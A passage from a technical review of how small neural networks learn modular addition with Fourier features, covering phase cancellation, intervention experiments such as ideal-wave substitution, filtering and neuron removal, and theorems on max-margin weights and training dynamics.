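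For tanh, the correlation is only 0.05 because the neurons lie on two lines, one where the rule holds and one where the output phase is off by half a turn. Ignoring half turns raises the correlation to 0.97. Swaroop leaves the explanation to future work, but the symmetry of tanh accounts for the second line. Since tanh(−h) = −tanh(h), reversing the signs of a neuron's three weight lists and its bias leaves its contribution to the logits unchanged. The reversal shifts each of the three phases by half a turn. The sum α + β therefore gains a full turn, which makes no difference, while the output phase gains only half a turn, so the same neuron can lie on either line.

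With shared input weights, the rule predicts that the output phase is twice the input phase. He and colleagues plotted one against the other for the 512 neurons of their ReLU network at p = 23, and the points lie on the predicted line. The phase rule is the best supported of the formula's predictions about trained weights, since it holds across activations, moduli, optimisers and both kinds of input weights.

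### Random phases or tuned ones?

Training could produce phases that behave like independent random draws, as in the random-phase construction, or phases that cancel better than random ones would.

He et al. tested how evenly the phases cover the circle. For the neurons at one frequency, they averaged the cosines and sines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ, where φ is a neuron's input phase. All the averages were close to zero. Zero averages for 2φ and 4φ are the two cancellation conditions for shared input weights. The averages for φ and 3φ matter because the network uses ReLU, whose linear half leaves unwanted waves with those phases.

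The test shows that the phases cover the whole circle, but it is less able to distinguish even spacing from random draws. With about 47 neurons per frequency, random phases would typically give averages only about 0.1 away from zero, which also looks close to zero in a plot. He et al. describe the phases as approximately independent and uniform.

Largely the same team has a theoretical result for separate input weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies squaring networks that learn the operation of a finite group, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. For groups in which the order of the inputs doesn't matter, it shows that random initial weights lead to phases that are uniform on the circle and independent of the neuron's frequency. This result describes the whole population of neurons in a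 network trained on the complete table, and does not establish how well the phases of one finite network cancel.

Gromov, by contrast, says that the trained phases are not independent draws, which would explain why trained networks need less width than the hand-written weights. The Fourier image of the q = 6 logit is some evidence for this. After gradient descent, it no longer has the weak peaks for 2n, 2m and m − n that the hand-written weights produce. These peaks belong to the terms with leftover phases α − β, β − α and 2α, so something in the trained network suppresses these terms better than random phases do. That could be the phases, but the amplitudes or imperfect waveforms could also contribute. Gromov also describes the trained phases as "approximately random", which is not entirely consistent with the claim that they are not independent.

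Swaroop read the frequencies and phases off trained ReLU networks, discarded everything else and used them to build new networks from cosines of equal amplitude. These networks got 99.96% of the held-out pairs right. Hand-built networks of the same width, 256 neurons, but with random phases got 97.9% right, making about 50 times as many errors. With random phases, a network needs somewhere between 384 and 512 neurons to match the networks built from trained phases. The two kinds of network differ only in their frequencies and phases, and drawing the frequencies at random made no difference in Swaroop's tests, so the trained phases must cancel better than independent ones.

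This can be consistent with the theory. In He and colleagues' analysis, neurons develop separately while the weights are small, so their phases start out as independent as the initial weights. Later in training, all the neurons affect the same loss, and better cancellation lowers it. Better cancellation can also help more in networks like Swaroop's, because random phases leave relatively more noise when there are few neurons at each frequency.

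Nobody seems to have tested trained phases against all seven exact cancellation conditions for separate input weights. A simple test would be to average the unit vectors for each of the seven phases at each frequency, then compare the length of each average with 0.89/√K, the mean length for K random phases. Trained networks of moderate width can't meet all the conditions exactly. At p = 97, meeting them at all 48 frequencies takes 288 equally strong squaring neurons, and Swaroop's networks had 256.

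### Amplitudes

Cancellation also depends on the amplitudes. A neuron with larger weights has a longer arrow, and phases that cancel for arrows of equal length generally don't cancel if the lengths differ.

In He and colleagues' network, all 512 neurons have nearly the same input amplitude and nearly the same output amplitude. Swaroop also reports uniform amplitudes, but only late in training. The evidence is a comparison of two versions of the cosine networks, one with the trained amplitudes and biases and one with equal amplitudes and no biases. At the end of training, the first version had 99.97% accuracy and the second 99.96%. When the networks had only just fitted the training pairs, the first had 45% and the second 81%. At that stage the trained amplitudes were still uneven or the biases were too large, and the comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

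The formula has no biases, and the final networks come close to having none. After correcting for the vertical offset of the input waves, Swaroop found an average bias of 0.009 in structured neurons, about 2% of the typical input amplitude of 0.45. No structured neuron had a bias above 0.06.

Equal amplitudes describe the structured neurons only. The formula has no counterpart to the dead and unstructured neurons in Swaroop's networks.

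The formula also gives the input and output waves the same amplitude, but the amplitudes can differ when the input weights are shared. The equations for early training from He and colleagues imply that the square of the input amplitude minus twice the square of the output amplitude stays constant as both grow. The input amplitude therefore approaches √2 times the output amplitude. The same calculation with separate input weights gives equal amplitudes, as in the formula. With squaring neurons, the ratio only rescales the logits, so it doesn't affect the network's answer.

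### How the architecture ties the input phases together

Whether α and β can differ depends on how the two numbers enter the network. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compares four designs at p = 59. Each uses one learned embedding for both numbers. One adds the two embeddings before passing them to the neurons, and another concatenates them. The other two are transformers, which first pass the embeddings through an attention layer, with fixed, uniform weights in one and trainable weights in the other.

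If the network adds the two embeddings, each neuron applies the same weights to both numbers, so its phases α and β must be equal, but if the network concatenates them, the phases can differ. In networks with attention, the relation between the phases has to be measured.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at all K neurons with the same frequency together. Each pair (n, m) gives a point in K-dimensional space whose coordinates are the neurons' summed inputs. The identity for the cosine of a sum shows that this point depends on only four numbers, cos θn, sin θn, cos θm and sin θm, where θ is 2πf/p as before. When α and β vary independently, the point depends on all four, and the 59² = 3,481 points lie on a torus, the surface of a ring, with one circle for n and one for m. When α = β in every neuron, the point depends only on the sums cos θn + cos θm and sin θn + sin θm, and the points fill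 a flat disc.

The disc carries less information than the torus. All pairs whose angles θn and θm are about half a turn apart land near its centre, whatever their sum. This is the weakness of shared input weights at a single frequency, described geometrically.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most, clearly separated the designs. In one example network with added inputs, and in one example of each attention type, the first two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, as expected for a disc. In the example with concatenated inputs, four directions each accounted for about 25%.

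These percentages also depend on the phases. Let r be the length of the average arrow for α − β. If the amplitudes are equal and each phase covers the circle evenly, the first two directions have a share of (1 + r)/2. A share above 99% then means r is above 0.98, so α and β typically differ by less than about 12 degrees. In such a network, the terms with α − β, which produce the side peaks at 2n and 2m, keep nearly their full strength.

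With concatenated inputs, four equal shares require the arrows for α − β, α + β, 2α and 2β to cancel. These are four of the seven exact conditions, so the analysis comes closer than any other published result to testing them. The test is weak, however, because with 100 neurons at one frequency, random phases would leave an average arrow of length 0.09 for each condition, which would be hard to detect from shares of "about 25%".

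For a larger sample, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the pair (n, m) that activates each neuron most strongly. Both input waves are at or near their highest at this pair, so it lies on the diagonal n = m if the phases are equal. They compared the designs using maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. The table gives this discrepancy for the positions of these pairs and for their distances from the diagonal.

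| Designs compared | Position | Distance from diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform and trainable attention | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Added inputs and uniform attention | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Added inputs and trainable attention | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Trainable attention and concatenated inputs | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Uniform attention and concatenated inputs | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Added and concatenated inputs | 0.29 | 0.95 |

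With added inputs, the peaks sit exactly on the diagonal. With concatenated inputs, they spread broadly over the whole torus. This result is the most informative about training, because a network with concatenated inputs could have learned equal phases and did not. The two attention types are very similar and fall between these cases, somewhat closer to added inputs, with peaks that spread a little to either side of the diagonal. The paper gives 703 as the total number of networks in one place and as the number for each design in another, but the sample is large either way.

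A second estimate of the phases, from the centre of mass of each neuron's activity, gave broadly similar results, but it is weaker evidence. The paper's formula counts each pair of numbers in proportion to the absolute value of the neuron's summed input. For a pure cosine neuron, this value stays the same when both numbers shift by half a turn, so the contributions from opposite sides cancel almost exactly and leave no clear centre.

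Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also counted holes in the cloud of points for 100 training runs of each design. A disc has no holes, while a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed cavity. In the first layer, networks with added inputs and both attention types mostly produced discs, and networks with concatenated inputs produced toruses.

At least in the first layer, networks with uniform and trainable attention look almost the same, although *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argued that the two kinds of attention lead to different algorithms. The match with the formula isn't perfect. With trainable attention, a few neurons also receive a wave that depends on n + m before the activation is applied, because the attention layer has already multiplied the inputs to some extent.

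### Phases as sample points of an integral

In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues offer another way to understand the phases. They study one-layer ReLU transformers of the disc type and interpret the neuron layer as performing numerical integration, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve.

The integral follows from the formula for shared phases. If both input phases are φ, a neuron's summed input is

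2 cos(θ(n − m)/2) · cos(θ(n + m)/2 + φ).

The first factor is the same for every neuron at that frequency, so only the second one depends on the phase. (If the first factor is negative, its sign shifts φ by half a turn, which becomes a full turn in the output phase 2φ.) Applying ReLU to the second factor, multiplying by the output wave and integrating φ over the whole circle gives

∫ ReLU(cos(θ(n + m)/2 + φ)) · cos(θq + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(θ(n + m − q)).

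The right-hand side is the signal, with no unwanted terms. A real network has a finite number of neurons, so it can only approximate the integral by a sum of rectangles, one per neuron. Each rectangle's height is the value of the integrand at that neuron's phase, and its width should be that neuron's share of the circle.

A neuron's amplitudes set the width of the arc it represents on the circle of phases. A neuron in a sparsely covered part of the circle should therefore have larger amplitudes than one in a crowded part, and equal amplitudes are ideal only if the phases are evenly spaced. A network with uneven phases could still add accurately if its amplitudes compensated for the gaps.

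With 50 evenly spaced phases and equal amplitudes, the sum differs from the integral by less than half a percent of the signal. With 50 random phases, the typical error at the correct answer is about 45%, and the network has to average it out using its other frequencies. The difference between even and random spacing is much larger than anything visible in averages over φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ, so measuring the gaps between neighbouring phases would be a more sensitive test of how far training has tuned them.

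## Interventions: removing neurons and substituting ideal waves

Trained weights can closely resemble the formula even if the network doesn't depend on the resemblance. A cosine accounts for about 95% of the variance in a wave with a flattened top, and the network's accuracy could depend on the other 5%. The periodic neurons could also have too little influence on the logits to affect the network's predictions.

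Interventions test the role of the cosines by changing the network and measuring its accuracy again. The cosines are sufficient if the network still works after researchers delete everything else, and necessary if it fails after they delete the cosines. Both tests require a control, because almost any large change lowers a network's accuracy, and a rebuilt network may work only because of what the researcher put into it.

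### Substituting ideal waves

Swaroop's substitution takes four numbers from each trained neuron: the strongest frequency in its first input list and one phase from each of its three lists. It then replaces the trained weights with ideal waves of amplitude 1 and uses no biases. The waves are either all cosines, or square waves for the inputs and cosines for the outputs. The output phase comes from the trained output list, so the procedure doesn't impose the phase-sum rule.

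Networks trained on correct labels are already nearly perfect, which leaves almost nothing to recover, so networks trained on partly wrong labels are more informative. Swaroop mislabeled up to 30% of the roughly 2,820 training pairs and saved each network when it first reached 99% accuracy on its training labels, long before any grokking. The table gives average accuracy on held-out pairs over 15 runs.

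| Wrong labels | Stage | Trained network | All cosines | Square inputs, cosine outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | End of training | 99.98 | 99.96 | 99.92 |
| 10% | End of training | 55.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| 20% | End of training | 5.2 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| 30% | End of training | 0.40 | 94.3 | 95.8 |
| 0% | Training labels just fitted | 0.00 | 81.0 | 85.2 |
| 30% | Training labels just fitted | 0.10 | 61.4 | 67.6 |

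A network trained with 30% wrong labels scores below the 1% or so expected from guessing. Replacing its weights with cosines of the same frequencies and phases gets 94.3% of the pairs right. As a control, Swaroop applied the same procedure to random weights, and the resulting networks scored about 1%, so the ideal waves need some information from the trained weights to perform addition.

### Was the algorithm already there?

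Swaroop concludes that grokking "sharpens" an algorithm already in the weights during memorisation. Alternatively, the weights may hold only a faint trace of it at that stage, and the substituted ideal waves supply the rest.

The substitution certainly supplies a lot. When the ReLU networks had just fitted their training labels, none of their neurons was clearly periodic, and few had the same strongest frequency in all three lists. From the average periodicity score, the strongest wave in an input list accounted for only about a tenth of the list's squared amplitude, hardly more than in random numbers. The procedure deletes the other nine tenths, gives all three lists one frequency, makes the amplitudes equal and sets the biases to zero. (Swaroop's description leaves open which frequency the phases come from when the lists disagree. The reported phase agreement would be much lower if it weren't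 the same frequency for all three.)

A hand-built network of 256 ReLU neurons, with cosine weights and random phases that follow the phase-sum rule, scores 97.9% without any training. When ideal waves are substituted, the trained weights therefore need to contribute only an output phase close to α + β, so the substitution mainly tests the phase-sum rule.

It is also a forgiving test. The correlation between α + β and the output phase was 0.68 at this stage, which corresponds to typical errors of very roughly 45 degrees. Errors of that size multiply the signal by about 0.68 and leave the noise almost unchanged. Since the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the width, the 256 neurons should do about as well as

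256 × 0.68² ≈ 118

neurons that follow the rule exactly. Hand-built cosine networks of that width get about 70% of the pairs right, and the substituted networks got 81%. The difference isn't surprising, given that the correlation varied considerably between runs. A partial phase agreement is thus enough to explain most of the recovered accuracy.

Theory gives good reason to expect partial agreement early in training. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, the first gradients act on each frequency separately and turn its three phases towards the rule. Random wrong labels weaken this push in proportion to their share and add random errors that average zero. With 30% wrong labels, 70% of the push remains, in the same direction. The derivation assumes small initial weights and an activation that is smooth near zero, so it doesn't strictly cover ReLU. He and colleagues studied ReLU networks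 and describe the memorising network as a "perturbed Fourier solution" in which all of a neuron's frequencies are still growing, at different rates.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Swaroop's. During memorisation, the phases already carry information about the rule, but the network doesn't yet have single-frequency neurons that could use it. This fits the usual account of grokking, summarised in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), in which the part that generalises grows gradually during the plateau and the part that memorises disappears afterwards.

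Another control would be to read the three phases at a random frequency instead of the strongest one. If the network still worked with the substituted waves, the phase agreement would be spread over the whole spectrum, and the neuron would not yet have specialized in one frequency.

### Filtering without adding anything

Liu and Lu avoid part of this problem with a gentler procedure. For each neuron, they find the strongest frequency in the output list, keep that frequency's wave in all three lists, and delete the rest. The waves keep their trained amplitudes and phases. For comparison, they build a second network from the deleted parts.

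The experiments used ReLU networks trained on half the pairs at p = 113, with widths up to 4,097. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, leaving only about 1,280 of the 6,384 correct, the filtered networks reached near-perfect accuracy on held-out pairs. The networks made from the deleted parts still reproduced many of the wrong labels but contributed little on held-out pairs.

This is better evidence that the trained weights contain the rule, because the filter only deletes. But the filter still forces the three lists to share a frequency, and Liu and Lu note that it relies on knowing which kind of structure to look for. They also note that the two parts don't add up to the original network, because ReLU applied to a sum generally differs from the sum of the two ReLU outputs.

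These results come from much wider networks than Swaroop's, at the end of training (200,000 steps). They support the claim that networks can learn the rule even when memorised errors obscure it, but they don't show that the rule is usable as soon as the network has fitted its training labels.

Filtering also improved the test accuracy of networks trained on correct labels, and of squaring networks, whose accuracy with wrong labels otherwise stopped rising with width. In a transformer trained with wrong labels, Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the final layer:

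| Accuracy on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with correct labels | 100% | 98.1% |
| Training pairs with wrong labels | 100% | 36.8% |
| Held-out pairs | 76.8% | 87.8% |

The rise on held-out pairs is hard to explain as general damage, but a comparison with 20 random frequencies would show whether the choice of frequencies matters.

### Removing neurons

If the periodic neurons perform the addition, removing the others should barely affect accuracy. Swaroop tested this by removing the weakly periodic neurons, about 23 of the 256, from networks trained on correct labels. Accuracy changed by 0.0004 on average, or about three of the roughly 6,600 held-out pairs. Changing the threshold for periodicity had very little effect on the result.

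This is consistent with the formula but weak evidence for it. The silenced neurons have small output weights, so they would have little effect whatever they computed. Swaroop does not report silencing the same number of periodic neurons for comparison.

The result also doesn't hold equally well for other activations. Silencing the weakly periodic neurons lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points with GELU, 1.1 with squaring and 3.8 with SiLU, even though only about 14 neurons are silenced in the SiLU case. Some neurons without a clean wave evidently help with pairs outside the training set.

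How many neurons a network can lose also depends on how it was trained. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers at p = 31. With ordinary training, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer were nearly unused. The researchers then kept the data, initial weights and optimiser the same but rescaled the gradients to be equal in size for every neuron in this layer. The new networks still used a Fourier method but spread it over almost all the neurons. They were more robust to random deletions, although their test accuracy was about two points lower. A network's tolerance for missing neurons is therefore weak evidence of whether it follows the formula.

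Doshi and colleagues have a stronger test because they removed neurons from both ends of the ranking. They took the squaring network that had memorised its 35% of random labels and still generalised, and removed its neurons one at a time in order of IPR:

| Removed first | Held-out pairs | Training pairs with correct labels | Training pairs with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest IPR | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
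| Highest IPR | Falls | Falls | Stays high |

Each order of removal serves as a control for the other. The two orders reduce different kinds of accuracy, which would not happen if removal simply damaged the network. The non-periodic neurons hold the memorised errors, and the periodic ones produce the correct sums. The middle column shows that the network also relies on its periodic neurons for the correctly labelled training pairs, although it could have memorised those too.

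The ranking may not isolate periodicity, though. In their ReLU networks, Liu and Lu found that neurons with a high IPR also tend to have large weights. They defined a neuron's strength as the contribution it would make to a logit if its largest weights all coincided, which does not depend on whether the weights are periodic. For addition, removing neurons by strength worked about as well as removing them by IPR. Comparing periodic and non-periodic neurons of equal strength would separate the effect of periodicity from that of weight size.

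Removal is also much less effective than filtering in these networks. Liu and Lu chose the number of neurons to keep by testing on a separate set of pairs, and the best selection improved accuracy mainly when few labels were wrong. Filtering the selected neurons helped further, but filtering the whole network worked much better, so the discarded neurons must have contained useful waves. In a ReLU network with many wrong labels, the same neuron can hold part of the rule at one frequency and part of the memorised errors at others, so removing whole neurons can't separate the two.

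### Swapping the activation

Another intervention replaces the activation after training and leaves every weight unchanged. Swaps by He and colleagues at p = 23 showed that the even part of the activation matters. The table adds the losses and a result for eˣ.

| Activation | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, as trained | 100% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Absolute value | 100% | 0.000 |
| x² | 100% | 0.000 |
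| x⁴ | 100% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| x⁸ | 100% | 0.051 |
| eˣ | 100% | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| x | 4.1% | 4.25 |
| x³ | 3.6% | 3.89 |

The formula predicts this pattern. With shared input weights and input phase φ, a neuron's summed input is proportional to cos u, where u = θ(n + m)/2 + φ and θ is 2πf/p. The output wave has phase 2φ. If the phases cover the circle evenly, the only part of the activation's output that survives the sum over neurons is the part that also contains 2φ, which is the cos 2u term. The powers of a cosine are

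cos² u = ½ + ½ cos 2u
cos³ u = ¾ cos u + ¼ cos 3u
cos⁴ u = ⅜ + ½ cos 2u + ⅛ cos 4u.

The term cos 2u appears in every even power and in no odd power. The function eˣ is neither even nor odd, but it still works because any function is the sum of an even part and an odd part, and the phases cancel the odd part.

High powers work less well, probably because the summed input also contains the factor cos(θ(n − m)/2), which the activation raises to the same power. When θ(n − m)/2 is 45 degrees, squaring multiplies the signal by 1/2, but the eighth power multiplies it by 1/16. With high powers, the network therefore relies on fewer frequencies for each pair (n, m).

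The failure with x is not evidence for the formula, because no network of this kind can do modular addition without a nonlinear activation. The failure with x³ is more informative. The look-up network with one neuron for every pair would still work with x³, because the correct answer would score 8 and every wrong answer 2. The network in He and colleagues' paper fails with x³, as a network of cosines with balanced phases should.

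Liu and Lu made similar swaps in networks trained with wrong labels. They replaced ReLU with squaring or with a reversed ReLU, which outputs −h when the summed input h is negative and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on held-out pairs stayed the same or rose, and accuracy on the wrong labels fell.

The reversed ReLU equals ½|h| − ½h, so swapping it in for ReLU keeps the even half and only changes the sign of the linear half. Summed over the neurons, the linear half adds a function of n plus a function of m to each logit, which can't compute the sum but can help memorise labels. The correct sums therefore depend mostly on the even half, as in the formula, while the memorised errors also need the linear half.

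For the dispute about memorisation, this test has an advantage over both substitution and filtering, because it changes no weights and requires no choice of frequency. It would be worth applying to Swaroop's early checkpoints, which score 0.00% on held-out pairs, well below chance. The linear half may be part of the reason. If a pair (n, m) is missing from the training set and all the labels are correct, no training example containing n or m has the answer n + m, so training pushes both functions to lower that answer's logit. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value would remove this effect. If accuracy then rose far above chance, the unchanged weights would already contain a working method of addition, which would greatly strengthen Swaroop's conclusion.

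## What has been proved about training ending at these weights

Experiments show where particular training runs ended, but not whether other runs have to end in the same place. A few theorems address that question. All of them assume training on the complete table of p² pairs, so they don't explain how a network trained on part of the table generalizes to the rest.

### The largest margin

The theorem by Morwani and colleagues that limits the margin also determines the form of the weights that reach the limit. It covers squaring networks with separate input weights, a prime p above 2 and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 384 at p = 97. It measures the size of the weights as before, by adding the cubes of the neurons' lengths and taking the cube root (the L2,3 norm). A network with the largest possible margin for its norm has to use every frequency, as already mentioned, and in each of its neurons

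- the three weight lists are cosines with the same frequency and the same amplitude
- the output phase is α + β.

The main idea of the proof is short. Take a neuron's contribution to the correct logit, subtract its average contribution to the wrong ones, and average over all pairs. The result is proportional to

Σ_f û[f] · v̂[f] · ŵ[−f],

where û, v̂ and ŵ are the Fourier coefficients of the neuron's three lists and f runs over the non-zero frequencies. Because each term is a product of three coefficients, concentration pays. If a neuron splits its squared amplitude equally between two frequencies, every coefficient shrinks by a factor of √2 and every product by 2√2, so the two frequencies together give only 71% of what one would. The phase-sum rule comes from the same expression, since the product is real and positive when the output phase equals α + β.

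Other solutions have much smaller margins. At p = 97, for example, the look-up network with one neuron per input pair has about a seventh of the largest possible margin.

The proof also implies a constraint on the phases that the theorem doesn't state. In a network with the largest margin, every pair has the same margin, and all the wrong answers to a pair have the same logit. The output is therefore an exact spike with no unwanted terms, so the phases at each frequency meet all seven cancellation conditions when each neuron's arrow is given a length equal to the cube of its amplitude. Random phases at finite width don't meet these conditions, so the largest margin requires balanced phases. Each frequency also needs at least six neurons, so no network with fewer than 288 neurons can reach the maximum at p = 97.

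### What the norm leaves open

Morwani and colleagues quote a 2019 theorem by Wei and colleagues that links the maximum margin to training. It applies to networks that minimise the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the norm. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the margin of such a network, relative to its norm, approaches the maximum. The theorem doesn't establish that gradient descent finds such a network. In Morwani and colleagues' experiments, however, squaring networks trained with an L2,3 penalty approached the maximum margin, and almost all of the squared amplitude of each neuron's input weights was at one frequency.

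Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights instead. In a squaring network, a neuron of length r contributes signal in proportion to r³. Its penalty under the L2,3 norm is also r³, so spreading the same signal over more neurons does not increase the total penalty. Under ordinary weight decay its penalty is r², so one neuron of length 2 gives as much signal as eight neurons of length 1 with half the penalty.

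The choice of norm can change which frequencies are best. Suppose p = 97 and a network has six balanced neurons at each of the frequencies 1, 22, 33 and 47. For the same sum of squared weights, its margin is 64% larger than that of the 288-neuron network with all 48 frequencies. For the same L2,3 norm, its margin is less than half as large. The conclusion that a network must use every frequency therefore depends on the norm and doesn't carry over to squaring networks with ordinary weight decay. Swaroop's squaring networks were trained with weight decay and nearly half their neurons died, which is consistent with the idea that this penalty favours fewer, larger neurons.

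The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, for which ordinary weight decay is the natural counterpart of the L2,3 norm because doubling all the weights multiplies the logits by four instead of eight. When Morwani and colleagues trained a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency in a neuron's input weights typically accounted for about 90% of their squared amplitude. This is between the 100% of a cosine and the 81% of a perfect square wave, which fits the flattened waves that Swaroop found.

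### How one frequency wins

He et al. studied how the weights change during training. Their theorems cover squaring networks with shared input weights and small starting values, trained by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. While the weights are small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, and the neurons hardly affect one another's gradients. Lowering the loss is then the same as raising the average gap between the correct logit and the others, which is the central quantity in Morwani et al.'s proof.

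Within a neuron, each frequency also develops separately. Let a and b be its input and output amplitudes, and let D be its phase mismatch, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. The amplitudes grow according to

da/dt = 2p · a · b · cos D and db/dt = p · a² · cos D,

while the mismatch changes according to

dD/dt = −p · (4b + a²/b) · sin D.

(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its equations for the two separate phases give a plus.)

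A frequency's amplitudes grow quickly if they are already large and its phases nearly match. If the mismatch is more than 90 degrees, the amplitudes shrink at first, but the last equation shows that the phases move towards each other until the amplitudes start to grow. Only a mismatch of exactly 180 degrees doesn't change.

The phases align early. If a and b start out equal and b has since grown by a factor R, then

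sin D = sin D₀ / (R · (2R² − 1)),

where D₀ is the starting mismatch. A mismatch of 60 degrees is down to about 3.5 degrees by the time the output amplitude has doubled.

The competition takes longer to settle. Suppose three frequencies in one neuron start with equal amplitudes but different mismatches. Solving the equations numerically gives the growth of their output amplitudes at two moments:

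| Starting mismatch | Growth at the first moment | Growth at the second moment |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 60° | 5.6-fold | 11-fold |
| 90° | 3.0-fold | 4.1-fold |

All three frequencies have nearly perfect phases by the first moment. The frequency with the largest amplitude still grows faster than the others, because growth speeds up as amplitude increases, so a small difference in amplitude becomes a large one.

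He and colleagues prove a version of this for neurons whose frequencies all start with the same amplitude. With high probability, the frequency with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate the neuron. In an ordinary random start, the amplitudes differ, and the paper's experiments show that a larger starting amplitude also helps a frequency dominate. The theorems describe only the early stage of training. Once the logits are large enough to change the predicted probabilities, the neurons influence one another and the equations no longer hold.

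He and colleagues report that squaring networks often train unstably, because the same accelerating growth lets a few neurons with well-matched starting phases outgrow the rest. Their clean experimental results, with nearly equal amplitudes, come from ReLU networks, for which they prove much less.

The ReLU result covers one gradient step on a neuron that already has a single frequency f. If the phases match, the step leaves the phases at f unchanged but adds weight at multiples of f, and the amount at r times f falls roughly as 1/r². Only odd multiples appear in the input weights. (The proposition states this restriction for the output weights, but the paper's own experiment and a direct calculation both show that it applies to the input weights.) For large p, the gradient on the third harmonic of the input weights is 60% as strong as the gradient on f itself. This flattens the top of the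 wave, so even in theory a ReLU neuron's input weights don't stay exact cosines.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives another account of training. According to He and colleagues' summary, training raises a utility function over dormant neurons and lowers a cost function over active ones.

### Separate input weights and other groups

The theorem closest to Gromov's network comes from a June 2026 paper on group composition by He and colleagues. They prove that a randomly initialized squaring neuron with separate input weights ends, with probability 1, at a single frequency and obeys the phase-sum rule. The result extends to every finite group, with the group's irreducible representations (its basic matrix-valued waves) replacing frequencies.

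The proof makes two assumptions that ordinary training doesn't satisfy. It holds each of the neuron's three weight lists at length 1, so only their shapes can change, and it replaces the loss with an approximation for small logits. He et al. show that the approximate and true losses lead to similar weights over any fixed stretch of time if the logits start small enough. But the theorem describes the limit of infinite time, so its conclusion isn't proved for the true loss.

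The paper also says the finished network has side peaks at 2n and 2m. But with separate input weights, these peaks cancel in a wide network if α and β are independent, as observed in the paper's own experiments.

### A neuron that never settles on one frequency

Memana answers a narrower question from a list of open problems. It shows that training does not always lead a single ReLU neuron to a single frequency, even if the neuron is active for at least one pair at the start. The result applies to a neuron with separate input weights, where p is a prime of at least 5 and training uses gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss without weight decay.

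A numerical case of Memana's example shows why. For p = 5, let the starting weights be

- first input list: 0.1, −1, −1, −1, −1
- second input list: 0.1, −1, −1, −1, −1
- output list: −1, 0, 0, 0, 0.

Only the pair (0, 0) activates the neuron, with a summed input of 0.2. The correct answer is 0, but the neuron's output weight for 0 is −1, so it lowers the correct logit. Training can reduce this harm by raising the output weight or lowering the summed input. Here the summed input reaches zero when the output weight has risen only from −1 to about −0.99. The neuron is then inactive for every pair and its gradient is zero, so its weights never change again.

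Each final list has one value at position 0 and another value everywhere else, so its spectrum is flat apart from the constant part. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies has 2/(p − 1) of the remaining squared amplitude, which is half for p = 5 and about 2% for p = 97.

If the neuron starts with a large enough summed input at (0, 0) and an output weight that favours the correct answer, it instead stays active and memorises that entry. Its weights then grow without limit, and their spectrum becomes just as flat. At p = 97 the average loss ends at 4.5742, compared with 4.5747 for giving every answer the same probability.

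Memana proves that both kinds of failure have positive probability when the starting weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, but doesn't estimate that probability. The probability of starting at one of these constructions is tiny at the usual moduli. They all start with exactly one active pair, which requires one of the two input lists to have at most one positive entry, since two in each list would make at least four pairs active. At p = 97, the chance that either list has so few positive entries is below 10⁻²⁶. More common starting points might fail too, but the proof doesn't show this. It refutes the claim that a ReLU neuron always ends at one frequency and leaves open whether it usually does.

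An appendix extends the result to gradient descent with a fixed step size and to smooth activations that are exactly zero for negative inputs. It doesn't cover Adam, training on small batches, or activations such as softplus that are positive everywhere. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the appendix, and Memana reviewed and edited it.

The counterexample rules out a general extension to ReLU of both sets of results on squaring neurons, in which every active neuron ends at one frequency. Assuming small starting weights would not make such an extension true, because the neuron in the example still dies if all its starting weights are shrunk by the same factor. The results for squaring neurons still hold, since a squaring neuron has no range of inputs over which its output and gradient are zero. The counterexample is also consistent with Morwani and colleagues' theorem, which requires at least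 4(p − 1) neurons.
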